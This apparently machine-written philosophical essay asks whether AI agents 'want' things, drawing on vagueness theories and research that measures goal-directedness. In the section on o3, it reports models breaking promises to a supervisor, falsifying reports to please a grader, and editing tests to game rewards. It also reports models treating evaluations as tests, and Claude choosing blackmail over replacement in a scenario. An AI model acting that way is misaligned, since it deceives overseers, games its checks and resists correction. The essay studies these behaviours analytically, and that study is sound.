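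Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by how people try to be informative in conversation. Listeners take "he is tall" in a strong sense, as true on every way of making "tall" precise (every "precisification"), so both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" seem false of a borderline man. "Tall and not tall" could never be true in this sense, so listeners switch to a weaker one, in which each half need only be true on at least one precisification. This account needs precisifications but not degrees.

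The results are also a problem for epistemicists, who would expect almost everyone to reject the contradiction and more people to answer "can't tell". They can reply that ordinary speakers don't realise they are ignorant of a sharp boundary. The rarity of "can't tell" answers is weak evidence against that reply, but epistemicists will find it harder to explain why so many people accepted the contradiction.

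Alxatib and Pelletier deliberately chose "tall", which depends on one measurement, and set aside words like "religion", which depend on many. "Wants" also depends on many, so when somebody says that a machine does and doesn't want something, they may mean that it wants it in one sense and not in another, which would not be a contradiction.

### Where people see a mind in a face

Looser and Wheatley (2010), in *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, directly tested where people place the start of a mind. They blended 20 faces of dolls and statues with photographs of similar-looking people, in equal steps from fully doll to fully human. Sixty students rated 11 images from each series on a scale from "definitely alive" to "definitely not alive".

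A face was equally likely to seem alive or not alive when it was 64 percent human. When the students scrolled through each series in steps of 2 percent and picked the first image that looked alive, that image was 67 percent human on average. Two months later, some of them rated the same faces on whether they had a mind, could make a plan and could feel pain. All three ratings tipped at about the same point as the ratings for being alive.

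As the percentage of human face increased, the ratings stayed low for most of the series and then climbed steeply, whereas ratings of how pleasant the faces looked rose in a fairly straight line. In a further test, 25 new participants saw two images in quick succession and judged whether they were the same. They noticed a difference much more reliably when the two images lay on opposite sides of the tipping point than when they were equally far apart elsewhere in the series.

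A degree theorist can accommodate a steep climb by making the conditionals near 64 percent less true than the others. The tipping point is a poor candidate for the epistemicist's hidden line because it moves. Looser and Wheatley found that it came later in the series when the doll was less realistic. The 2023 study *Robot occupations affect the categorization border between human and robot faces* found that a robot's occupation also affects where people put the border.

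These experiments measure which photographed faces look as if they have a mind, not the ability to plan. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), notes that superficial features such as physical appearance strongly influence which mental states people attribute to AI systems. If "wants" means whatever people use it to mean, those judgments matter, but they may reflect eyes and skin more than search depth.

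### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Degree theory doesn't determine which numbers to give the planners. One natural approach is to measure their goal-directedness, or how well we can explain or predict their behaviour by supposing that they pursue an outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's intentional stance.

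Their first example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. To calculate its score, we imagine many mice that pursue the cheese with different levels of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. We then choose the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, and see how much better it does than a coin toss:

MEG = max E[ log p(move) − log(1/m) ]

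Here p(move) is the probability that the imaginary mouse would make the real mouse's move, m is the number of possible moves, and E is the average over what the real mouse does. We take the maximum over all the imaginary mice. If the mouse makes several decisions in a row, we add up the differences.

If the real mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best imaginary mouse does the same, and the average of log p is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 in natural logarithms. For a coin toss, the average is log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

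A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could change the measure to make this score negative, but they keep the simpler version.

They tested MEG on a small grid where an agent tries to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff by the wind. The agent's score fell as they made its moves more random and as they enlarged the target, since hitting a big target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. A low score can also mean only that we guessed the wrong goal, so they treat MEG as a measure of the *evidence* for goal-directedness.

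Choosing the wrong thing to measure can also make a score too high. Any system with a fixed response to each input looks perfectly directed at producing those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore thought there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

### From the mouse to language models

Later researchers gave language models tasks with a result outside the text. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures mixed up goal-directedness with ability. A model may fail at a task because it can't do it, or because it doesn't make full use of abilities it has. Their formula compares the model's performance with the best it could have managed given its abilities:

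GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with these abilities − random result)

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly wrong each time. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 17, and the model's towers average 16.5. The model has achieved 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

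Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. All eight models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead with a worse arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

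In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task much like the planner series. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15, and compared each move with the best available one. The model did worse on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

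They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. This makes it harder to say what the model was aiming at, since the key could be a second, weaker goal or just a distraction.

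Arghal and colleagues also trained separate programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The activity held more information about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. The researchers examined this activity because behaviour alone can mislead. A system may fail only because it lacks the ability, and a system with different goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals.

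### Scores that depend on the observer

Two papers from 2025 argue that no such measure can be independent of the person using it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) starts with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. No move brings the mouse closer to cheese, so searching for it looks the same as wandering. MEG gives every such mouse a score of 0, because a system can't score above 0 for an outcome it has no power to affect. That rule may be sensible for measuring control, but it is a bad one for measuring wanting, because a householder whose boiler has broken can't warm the room and still wants it to be warm.

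Even with cheese in the grid, we have to specify the goal. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or later, or might only be trying to stop feeling hungry. Each description can give a different score. With a second mouse, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, so the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

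*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that each condition for agency requires a choice by the observer. On the account it adopts, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. We can draw a thermostat's boundary in several places. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees Celsius has the goal of doing so. Whether a device adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour we count, which also made it hard to decide whether C4 changes its rule or only its memory.

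A measurement can be useful even if it depends on a frame. A car's speed is relative to a frame, for example, but it has one correct value once we choose the road as the frame. Physicists also have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues say that they don't yet have a rigorous definition of a frame for agency and that it is unclear how to choose one. They suggest that predictive power might guide the choice, which would resemble Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires when attributing them helps predict its behavior.

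### Being more goal-directed and wanting more truly

Even if everyone agreed on a frame, a goal-directedness score would not be a degree of truth, just as a man's height is not the degree to which "he is tall" is true. The tallest man in Alxatib and Pelletier's line-up is four inches taller than the next, but "he is tall" may be completely true of both. The shortest man is over five feet in height, but only 1.3 percent of the students called him tall. To get from height to the truth of "tall", we need a rule that assigns a degree of truth to each height, and measuring the men does not give us that rule.

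The same goes for search depth and wanting. If it is completely true that planner 100 wants the cheese, it can't be truer of planner 1,000, which searches ten times as far. MEG can also stay the same as the search gets deeper. In an open four-by-four room, no two squares are more than six moves apart, so planners 6 to 100 all behave alike there and get the same score.

Suppose a thermostat decides once a minute whether to run the furnace, and the goal of keeping a room near 70 degrees Fahrenheit predicts every decision perfectly. The thermostat scores 0.69 for each decision, or about 998 over a day. The mouse that always goes toward the cheese makes one decision and scores 0.69. Nobody would conclude that the thermostat wants a warm room over a thousand times more truly than the mouse wants cheese. Under the formula of Everitt and colleagues, a thermostat could also get a perfect 1, because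 it uses every ability it has.

How strongly something wants an outcome is different from how true it is that it wants the outcome. A mild wish for a biscuit is still fully a wish. So "planner 50 wants the cheese a little" could mean that planner 50 has a weak desire, or that it is only partly true that planner 50 has any desire.

Levin's continuum and the increasingly "wantlike" behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares describe both concern how much of some property a system has. Neither is a measure of how true it is that the system wants anything.

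### False precision

Nothing about planner 50, or about how people use "wants", makes "planner 50 wants the cheese" true to degree 0.5 rather than 0.48. The formula n/100 was chosen for convenience. Degree theory also has a sharp line between the last planner for which "wants the cheese" is not completely true and the first for which it is, so it faces the same problem of higher-order vagueness as supervaluationism.

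A degree theorist can answer that the numbers are only a model, and that we shouldn't take every feature of the model seriously. This is a good answer for the sorites, because the shortfalls add up to 1 however we spread them over the series, so the explanation holds even if every individual number is wrong. But it helps much less with a single planner. To say whether it is more true than false that planner 50 wants the cheese, we need to know whether its number is above or below one half, and we can't settle that with the model.

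### When agency has several dimensions

The planners vary only in search depth, so we can at least put them in order. Most real systems differ in more ways than that. Dung proposes five dimensions of agency:

- **goal-directedness:** seeking or maintaining certain states in many kinds of situation;
- **autonomy:** acting without somebody else's prompting, and relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge;
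- **efficacy:** affecting the world without a go-between;
- **planning:** making decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period;
- **intentionality:** acting for reasons that the system can reflect on.

On this account, "A has higher agency than B" is literally true if A is at least equal to B on every dimension and higher on some. Planner 100 and C4, the thermostat that learns, can't be ranked this way. Planner 100 works out which moves lead to the cheese, which comes close to Dung's more demanding kind of goal-directedness, while C4 only learns how early to switch on. But C4 has more efficacy, because it runs a real furnace and planner 100 only moves a toy mouse around a virtual grid. Deeper search doesn't help planner 100 on the planning dimension, because Dung counts a system as planning only if it has learned how one outcome leads to another, and a programmer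 gave planner 100 its search.

This is a problem for degree theory because any two numbers can be compared. If every sentence has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, then "planner 100 wants the cheese" must be truer than "C4 wants the room to be warm", less true, or exactly as true. To decide which, we would have to weigh the dimensions against one another. In an invented example, C4 scores 0.3 for goal-directedness and 0.6 for autonomy, and planner 100 scores 0.8 and 0.2. Planner 100 is ahead by 0.5 to 0.45 if both dimensions count equally, but C4 is ahead by 0.5 to 0.4 if autonomy counts double.

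One response is to treat each acceptable set of weights as a precisification, and to call one system more of an agent than another only if it scores higher under every set. If every set of positive weights is acceptable, this gives the same ranking as Dung's rule. It also leaves many pairs of systems unranked, so degree theory, which was meant to be more informative than supervaluationism, ends up using the same method.

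Shea would add coherence, or unity of purpose, to Dung's list. Somebody at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep their friends' respect. Unless they weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, what they do for one will keep undoing what they did for the other. Theories that attribute goals based on behaviour already require some coherence, since there has to be a pattern to find, but theories that require real representations inside a system must add it separately. Shea thinks coherence matters more as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more complex, because more can conflict.

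Suppose planner 100 is in a corridor with cheese at one end and water at the other, and it tosses a coin before every move to decide which to pursue. Each time, it finds the shortest route and takes the first step. Since the coin is equally likely to send it left or right, it wanders up and down the corridor just as planner 0 would.

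## A language model trained into an agent: what the three replies say

Training a language model produces a real series of tiny steps, unlike the imaginary series of bacteria with ever longer memories. It starts with a program that prints gibberish and can end with an agent like C7, which runs a house by following requests in ordinary words.

### From text predictor to agent

A language model contains a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word. At first the weights are random. During pre-training, a program gives the model passages of text, checks how much probability the model assigned to the word that really came next, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability:

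change in weight = learning rate × (rise in score per unit of weight)

The learning rate is small, so a reader would rarely notice a difference after a single update. After many updates, the model can continue almost any text, but it is still a poor assistant. If asked a question about boilers, it may reply with five more questions, as if continuing a customer survey.

Developers then keep making small updates but change what earns a high score. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to requests. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as writing code that must pass tests, and an automated grader scores the attempts. The updates make the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts.

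The remaining additions need not change the model's weights. An ordinary program reads the model's output, runs any command it contains, adds the result to the text and has the model continue. This loop lets the model search files or operate a boiler. The program can also save notes for a later session, or pass the model's instructions to other copies of the model and return their results.

Version 0 of the model has random weights, and each training update produces the next version. The tolerance premise is that a single update never turns a model that wants nothing into one that wants something. With the learning thermostats we could always imagine a smaller change, but a model's weights have a smallest possible change because computers store each one with a limited number of digits. The versions therefore form a series of separate steps, like piles of wheat that differ by a grain.

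Training updates differ from grains of wheat because one update alters a vast number of weights and can weaken a tendency that earlier updates strengthened. In the invented series, no addition takes wanting away, but a model might start to want something, stop, and start again. If it did, more than one conditional in the sorites argument would be false.

### Whose side a model takes

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They wanted to know how far each version was doing what it believed its grader rewarded rather than what users or OpenAI intended. Watching a model work usually doesn't show this, because the two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what was intended.

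They solved this by changing the model's beliefs. They retrained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In these documents, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of behavior to imitate.

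Documents about the grader alone would have left the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes single quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. Making the grader's preferences conflict with the users' rules out that explanation.

The study covered three matters of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, some made-up European Union regulations. Four parties make six pairs, so each version needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 retrained copies. If R is the share of attempts that use a certain style, the measure was:

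gap = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(other party prefers it)

Here logit R is log(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. Højmark and colleagues used odds because a percentage already near 0 or 100 has little room to move. A gap above zero means the model's behavior favors the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please one party. In one test, a model trained to please the grader changed its style by 81 percentage points when the grader's and users' preferences were swapped. The method did worse with a model trained to please users, which appeared to favor the grader slightly in three of four tests. They attribute this more to the model's training than to their measurement, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

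The average gap over 14 coding tests rose from the early to the late version of o3 in every pairing that included the grader. It changed comparatively little in pairings among the other three parties. The rise was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and mixed on two of the other tests.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. In the other, they described the reverse. The models broke their promise this often:

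| Version | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

### How much of this is wanting

On the theory that wanting something means doing whatever you believe is likely to bring it about, changing a belief should change behaviour while the want stays the same. The late version fits this description well. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a vivid example, it works out that an honest refusal would fail the grader's tests, promises not to use the tool, and then uses it. It has considered the outcome of an action it doesn't take, the ability Davoody Beni regards as essential to agency.

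The results also nearly meet Bennett's unity condition. Quotation marks, broken promises and falsified reports have little in common except that, according to the documents, the grader favours them, so we can't easily describe the late version's behaviour across these tests without mentioning the grader.

A sceptic can reply that false information redirects a thermostat too, since McCarthy's candle can mislead one. But the candle does this only by heating the thermometer, while o3 combined information from its retraining with a new task that didn't mention it. Searle would still say that the model was only manipulating symbols, and the study provides no evidence for or against that objection.

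These results don't show what the late version wants, even if it does want something. An employee may flatter the boss to get a promotion, or because approval feels good in itself. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish a model that treats approval as an end from one that uses it to protect some other aim. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation, and most of their situations were short programming tasks.

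The rise doesn't prove that wanting grows gradually. Four versions are far too few to show a smooth rise, and the honesty tests compared only two, so the model's behaviour could have changed abruptly between saved versions. An average can also hide jumps. If the model switched sides suddenly on each of the 14 tests, but at a different time on each, the average would still climb gently. Even if the rise were perfectly smooth, it could cross a sharp line between feedback control and wanting.

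The early version isn't the bottom of the series either. It had already been through some reinforcement learning, and the grader's supposed preference already affected how often the model broke its promise.

The rise might also have a more ordinary cause. Later versions might absorb the documents better, or have more chances to recall them because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and found that none accounted for the rise. But their evidence about how the tendency grows comes from a single run, without the safety training that a company would normally add.

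Some further support comes from two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to get high scores by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the first model shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The second shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. Rewarding a model for gaming its tests can evidently strengthen this tendency, though by very different amounts.

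### Verdicts on an early, a middle and a late version

Take the claim "this version wants its grader's approval". We can use the honesty results, where swapping the preferences multiplied the odds by 2 for the early version and by 68 for the late one. Suppose the figure for some version in the middle is 20.

| Reply | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | true or false, probably false | true or false | true or false, more likely true than for the others |
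| Supervaluationism, if only the effect on behaviour counts | definitely false | indeterminate | definitely true |
| Supervaluationism, with other definitions of desire added | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Degree theory | slightly true | partly true | mostly true |

For an epistemicist, the study can only change our confidence about where the hidden line falls. If no version loses a want that an earlier one had, then all three want the grader's approval, only the middle and late ones do, only the late one does, or none does. Studying the models' internal activity could provide better evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found activity in Claude Fable 5 that represents its grader, and that steering the model against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its scores in training. If researchers examined closely spaced versions of a model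 and found that such a mechanism formed within a few hundred updates, an epistemicist would have some reason to think that wanting begins there. Williamson would still deny that we could identify the exact update.

A supervaluationist might make "wants" precise by choosing a minimum effect on the odds. Suppose any minimum from 5 to 50 is acceptable. The early version then meets none of these minimums, the late version meets all of them, and the middle version meets some.

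These clear verdicts disappear if we admit other definitions. On the pleasure-based theory, all three versions fail if they feel nothing. On the reward-based theory, the result depends on what we count as the system. Reward has shaped what these models do, but a separate training program did the scoring and changed the weights. Even the early version learns from reward if we include that program, but none of them does if we count only the model. With both theories included, every version meets some definition and fails another, so all three are indeterminate and the verdict no longer reflects the large difference between early and late. New experiments can change which definitions a version meets, but only an argument about what desire is can remove a definition from the list.

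Degree theory keeps the difference, because a claim can be truer of one version than of another. But neither the odds in the study nor goal-directedness scores are degrees of truth. Since the rise was mixed on some tests, a degree theorist also has to decide how much each kind of task counts. Tests on long projects could change the ranking, and so could evidence about memory, because a model that fails to recall the documents during a task will look as if it doesn't care what the grader prefers.

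Evidence of this kind may become harder to get. When researchers stated the grader's preference in the instructions, some models treated its conflict with users' preferences as a test. One of them, GPT-5.5, submitted code in the style that users were said to prefer. Partly to avoid this, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by retraining them, but they are unsure whether the method will keep working on models that can recognise that someone has altered their beliefs.

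### Planning without the simpler skills

Each controller keeps the abilities of the previous ones and adds to them, but language-model agents don't acquire abilities in that order. C4 learns from every morning the house warms up late, but HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* notes that AI models typically stop learning once they are in use. An agent could therefore explain well why the house warms up slowly and still start the furnace half an hour late every day, unless somebody arranged for it to save a note. Even C1 reacts whenever the room gets cold, while a language model computes nothing until a program sends it some text.

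HKU Bulletin adds that AI lacks some of the coherence we expect of beliefs. Shea thinks engineers will also have to give a system unity of purpose, through its design or training.

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, says that conversational models lack the biological self-maintenance, vulnerability and continuity over time that living things have. Until recently, only creatures with all three could hold a fluent conversation, so our brains treat fluency as a sign of an agent. Macrine thinks this is why people keep talking about what a chatbot wants even when they know it has no mind, and predicts that their reactions will depend on the signals a system gives off, whatever they believe about it. If so, our readiness to say that C7 "wants to know when you'll be home" is poor evidence that it wants anything. Macrine's account would also be a problem for theories that say our use of a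 word fixes its boundary, because that use would partly reflect a reaction we don't endorse.

Since the features can come in any order, it may be better to drop the idea of a ladder. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agents by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Each can vary by degrees, and together they make up an agent's profile. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A language model with tools can plan a week of heating, though it has never had to avoid a threat.

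A sorites argument needs its cases in a single order, and here we have to choose a path through these profiles to get one. We might raise planning first and autonomy later, or the other way round. The tolerance premise seems equally plausible on every path, and wanting might begin at a different point on each.

### Purposes of one's own

Perhaps none of these additions could produce wanting. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that at present these are imposed from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. Shea explains the difference by the way purposes and goal-directed behaviour arise together in nature, and finds nothing like this in current AI systems, even those that pursue goals nobody intended. On this view, o3's siding with its grader would not count as having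 a purpose of its own.

The philosopher Tom Cochrane reaches a similar conclusion in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He argues that a thermostat regulates temperature but doesn't have the goal of regulating it. AI agents come up with unexpected sub-goals, but he argues that these mean nothing apart from the aims of the people who program and instruct the agents. Running past a defender in football is similarly pointless unless someone is trying to score. Cochrane thinks that real agents have goals because they care about things, and that living beings can generate goals because their mental activity grows out of constantly rebuilding their bodies and keeping themselves alive.

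*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) also concludes that today's AI systems can't truly care about anything because they are not alive. It argues that even in living things, the constraints a genetic code imposes don't amount to desires or values.

These views support the slogan "one more loop is not enough" without relying on the tolerance premise. Shea's claim is about purposes, but someone could extend it to wanting like this:

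1. Nothing wants anything unless it has purposes of its own.
2. None of the additions from C1 to C7 gives a controller purposes of its own.
3. So none of the controllers wants anything.

Unlike the tolerance premise, this argument stops at C7, because the householder has purposes of their own. A critic can dispute the argument by denying that wanting requires such purposes, or by trying to show that some controller has them.

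The study of o3 is awkward for Cochrane's version of the second premise because OpenAI's leaders didn't tell the late version of the model to break promises whenever it believed the grader would reward doing so. Cochrane could reply that people built the grader and chose the tasks, so the aim still comes from them. But parents and teachers also give children many of their aims, and a child who learns to please an examiner may really want good marks.

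To answer this, we need to know what makes a purpose belong to the one who acts on it. Evolution may not make a purpose ours, even though nobody imposed hunger on us. González de Prado Salas argues in *Whose purposes?* that the purposes evolution supplies belong to lineages, not individual organisms. If so, a householder's hunger serves a purpose of the family line, and we need another reason to call it the householder's own.

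In *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, Smith (2020) argues against the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who saw no interesting difference between biological purposes and a person's intentions. Smith holds that intentions have a purpose in the here and now, while the brain mechanisms behind them have one in the deeper, evolutionary sense. A defender of AI agents could borrow this distinction. Training would explain where o3's tendency to please its grader came from, but it would leave open whether the model itself now aims at approval.

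Self-maintenance is a more definite test than ownership, but it also comes in small steps. Many robot vacuum cleaners already drive back to their chargers. An engineer could let one replace its own brush, then a wheel, then its battery, until it could rebuild every part. It is hard to believe that the machine gains its first goal when it becomes able to change a particular wheel.

Some AI systems have also acted as if they wanted to survive, though they have no body to rebuild. HKU Bulletin describes a fictional scenario in which Anthropic's model Claude could accept being replaced or blackmail an engineer, and it chose blackmail. Cochrane can reasonably say that this has nothing to do with keeping a body alive. Claude was also trained on human writing, so it may have produced what a character in such a story would do.

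### Where Shea's path ends

Shea allows that something other than living tissue could have purposes of its own. AI systems could move in that direction, and Shea already sees "tiny hints" of it. But if a system can go from imposed purposes to purposes of its own, it can do so in small steps, and that starts a new sorites argument. If all of a system's purposes come from outside, one more small step doesn't seem enough to give it a purpose of its own.

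People can change in a similar way. A girl who helps in the family bakery because her parents make her may be running it thirty years later because she loves it. The purpose has plainly become hers, though there need not have been a particular day when it did. So Shea can hold that imposed purposes really differ from one's own without being able to say where one turns into the other. For the stages in between, we again need one of the three replies.

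Shea proposes developing AI along other paths, as an increasingly powerful tool, so that only living things remain a source of purposes. If the boundary is vague or hidden, developers can't safely go right up to it, and will have to stop while their systems still clearly have no purposes of their own.

### Parts that care

Dennett had treated the difference between a thermostat and a person as a matter of how many senses, skills and connections each had. According to *Desire homuncularism*, he changed his mind late in his career and, drawing on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, suggested in 2017 that a genuine mind needs parts that have simple forms of caring and agency. The paper develops this into the claim that complex desires about the world must be built from simpler desires.

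It illustrates the idea by comparing a corporation with a volunteer club, and proposes that a real mind resembles the club. A corporation that replaces an employee goes on pursuing profit as before. If a club gains a member who would rather sing than play chess, the club's goals may change, because they come from its members' wishes.

By this standard, an agent that delegates work to other copies of a language model only gains workers. If it has one copy shop for fuel and another forecast the weather, it still has the goal somebody gave it, and replacing either copy doesn't change that goal. Adding any number of loops or workers wouldn't help the agent meet the standard.

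The same abstract argues that a club's goals are harder to fake than a corporation's. Someone could satisfy a corporation's desire for profit by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to deceive each club member separately. *Desire homuncularism* says that having many parts that care ties a system's desires to the world, just as extra senses tied the beliefs of Dennett's thermostat to it. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, have rich models of the game but goals as thin as a thermostat's. The paper suggests that the same may be true of language models, and describes such systems with the philosopher Keith Frankish's phrase "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have rich knowledge but no real desires.

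However, being hard to deceive isn't obviously the same as wanting something. An addict who can satisfy a craving with one chemical has a goal that is very easy to fake, yet may want little else.

The proposal also needs an account of where caring starts. If every desire were made of simpler desires, the explanation would never end. Deacon answers that two physical processes that would each burn out alone can slow each other down and so keep each other going. More elaborate purposes can grow from such pairs. But one process can slow another by a tenth or by a billionth, and either amount could be slightly smaller, so the sorites argument applies to these simplest pairs too.

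The sorites problem also returns in the middle. A corporation might give its employees' wishes a weight of one in a million when it sets its goals, then two in a million, and so on until it is run like a club. *Desire homuncularism* allows that a machine made of nonliving parts could have the right organisation, so engineers might one day try the same gradual change with teams of AI agents.

### The gradualist reply

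Gradualists answer that being alive, maintaining oneself and having one's own purposes are also matters of degree. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith told TIME that the properties of a mind emerge gradually, with no sharp cutoff. In the broad sense of "mind" he was discussing, a single-celled organism would have a mind because it has a definite boundary and processes some information, but a plant probably wouldn't.

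Chai and Railton apply this approach to purposes. They agree that people set most of the goals of today's AI agents, and that the agents' freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. But they think nothing in the idea of agency requires this to continue. Animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans, because fixed responses cope badly with changing circumstances, and an artificial agent might gain from doing the same. Chai and Railton also note that AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, got better as its developers removed human input. But it still played the game its developers had chosen, so it became more independent in how it pursued its goal but no freer to choose another.

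Levin (2026) goes further in *Ingressing Minds*. He argues that the distinction between organisms and machines is artificial, and that patterns from a non-physical realm, like the truths of mathematics, shape both to various degrees. Some of these patterns would themselves be kinds of minds. This would explain why things that aren't alive can have purposes too, but a gradualist doesn't need to believe it, because Chai and Railton's seven capacities involve nothing beyond ordinary physics and biology.

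The gradualist has a good reply to anyone who thinks a purpose is either wholly imposed or wholly one's own. A nurse can work a night shift both because the hospital requires it and because she cares about her patients. Shea's talk of a path allows for mixtures like this.

But showing that a property comes in degrees doesn't show that a particular system has any of it. To answer Shea, a gradualist has to find something in present AI agents that amounts to a small purpose of their own. An agent that kept pursuing an aim after its instructions ended, gave up other rewards for it and returned to it in new situations would be a better candidate than one that wrote a longer plan for heating the house.
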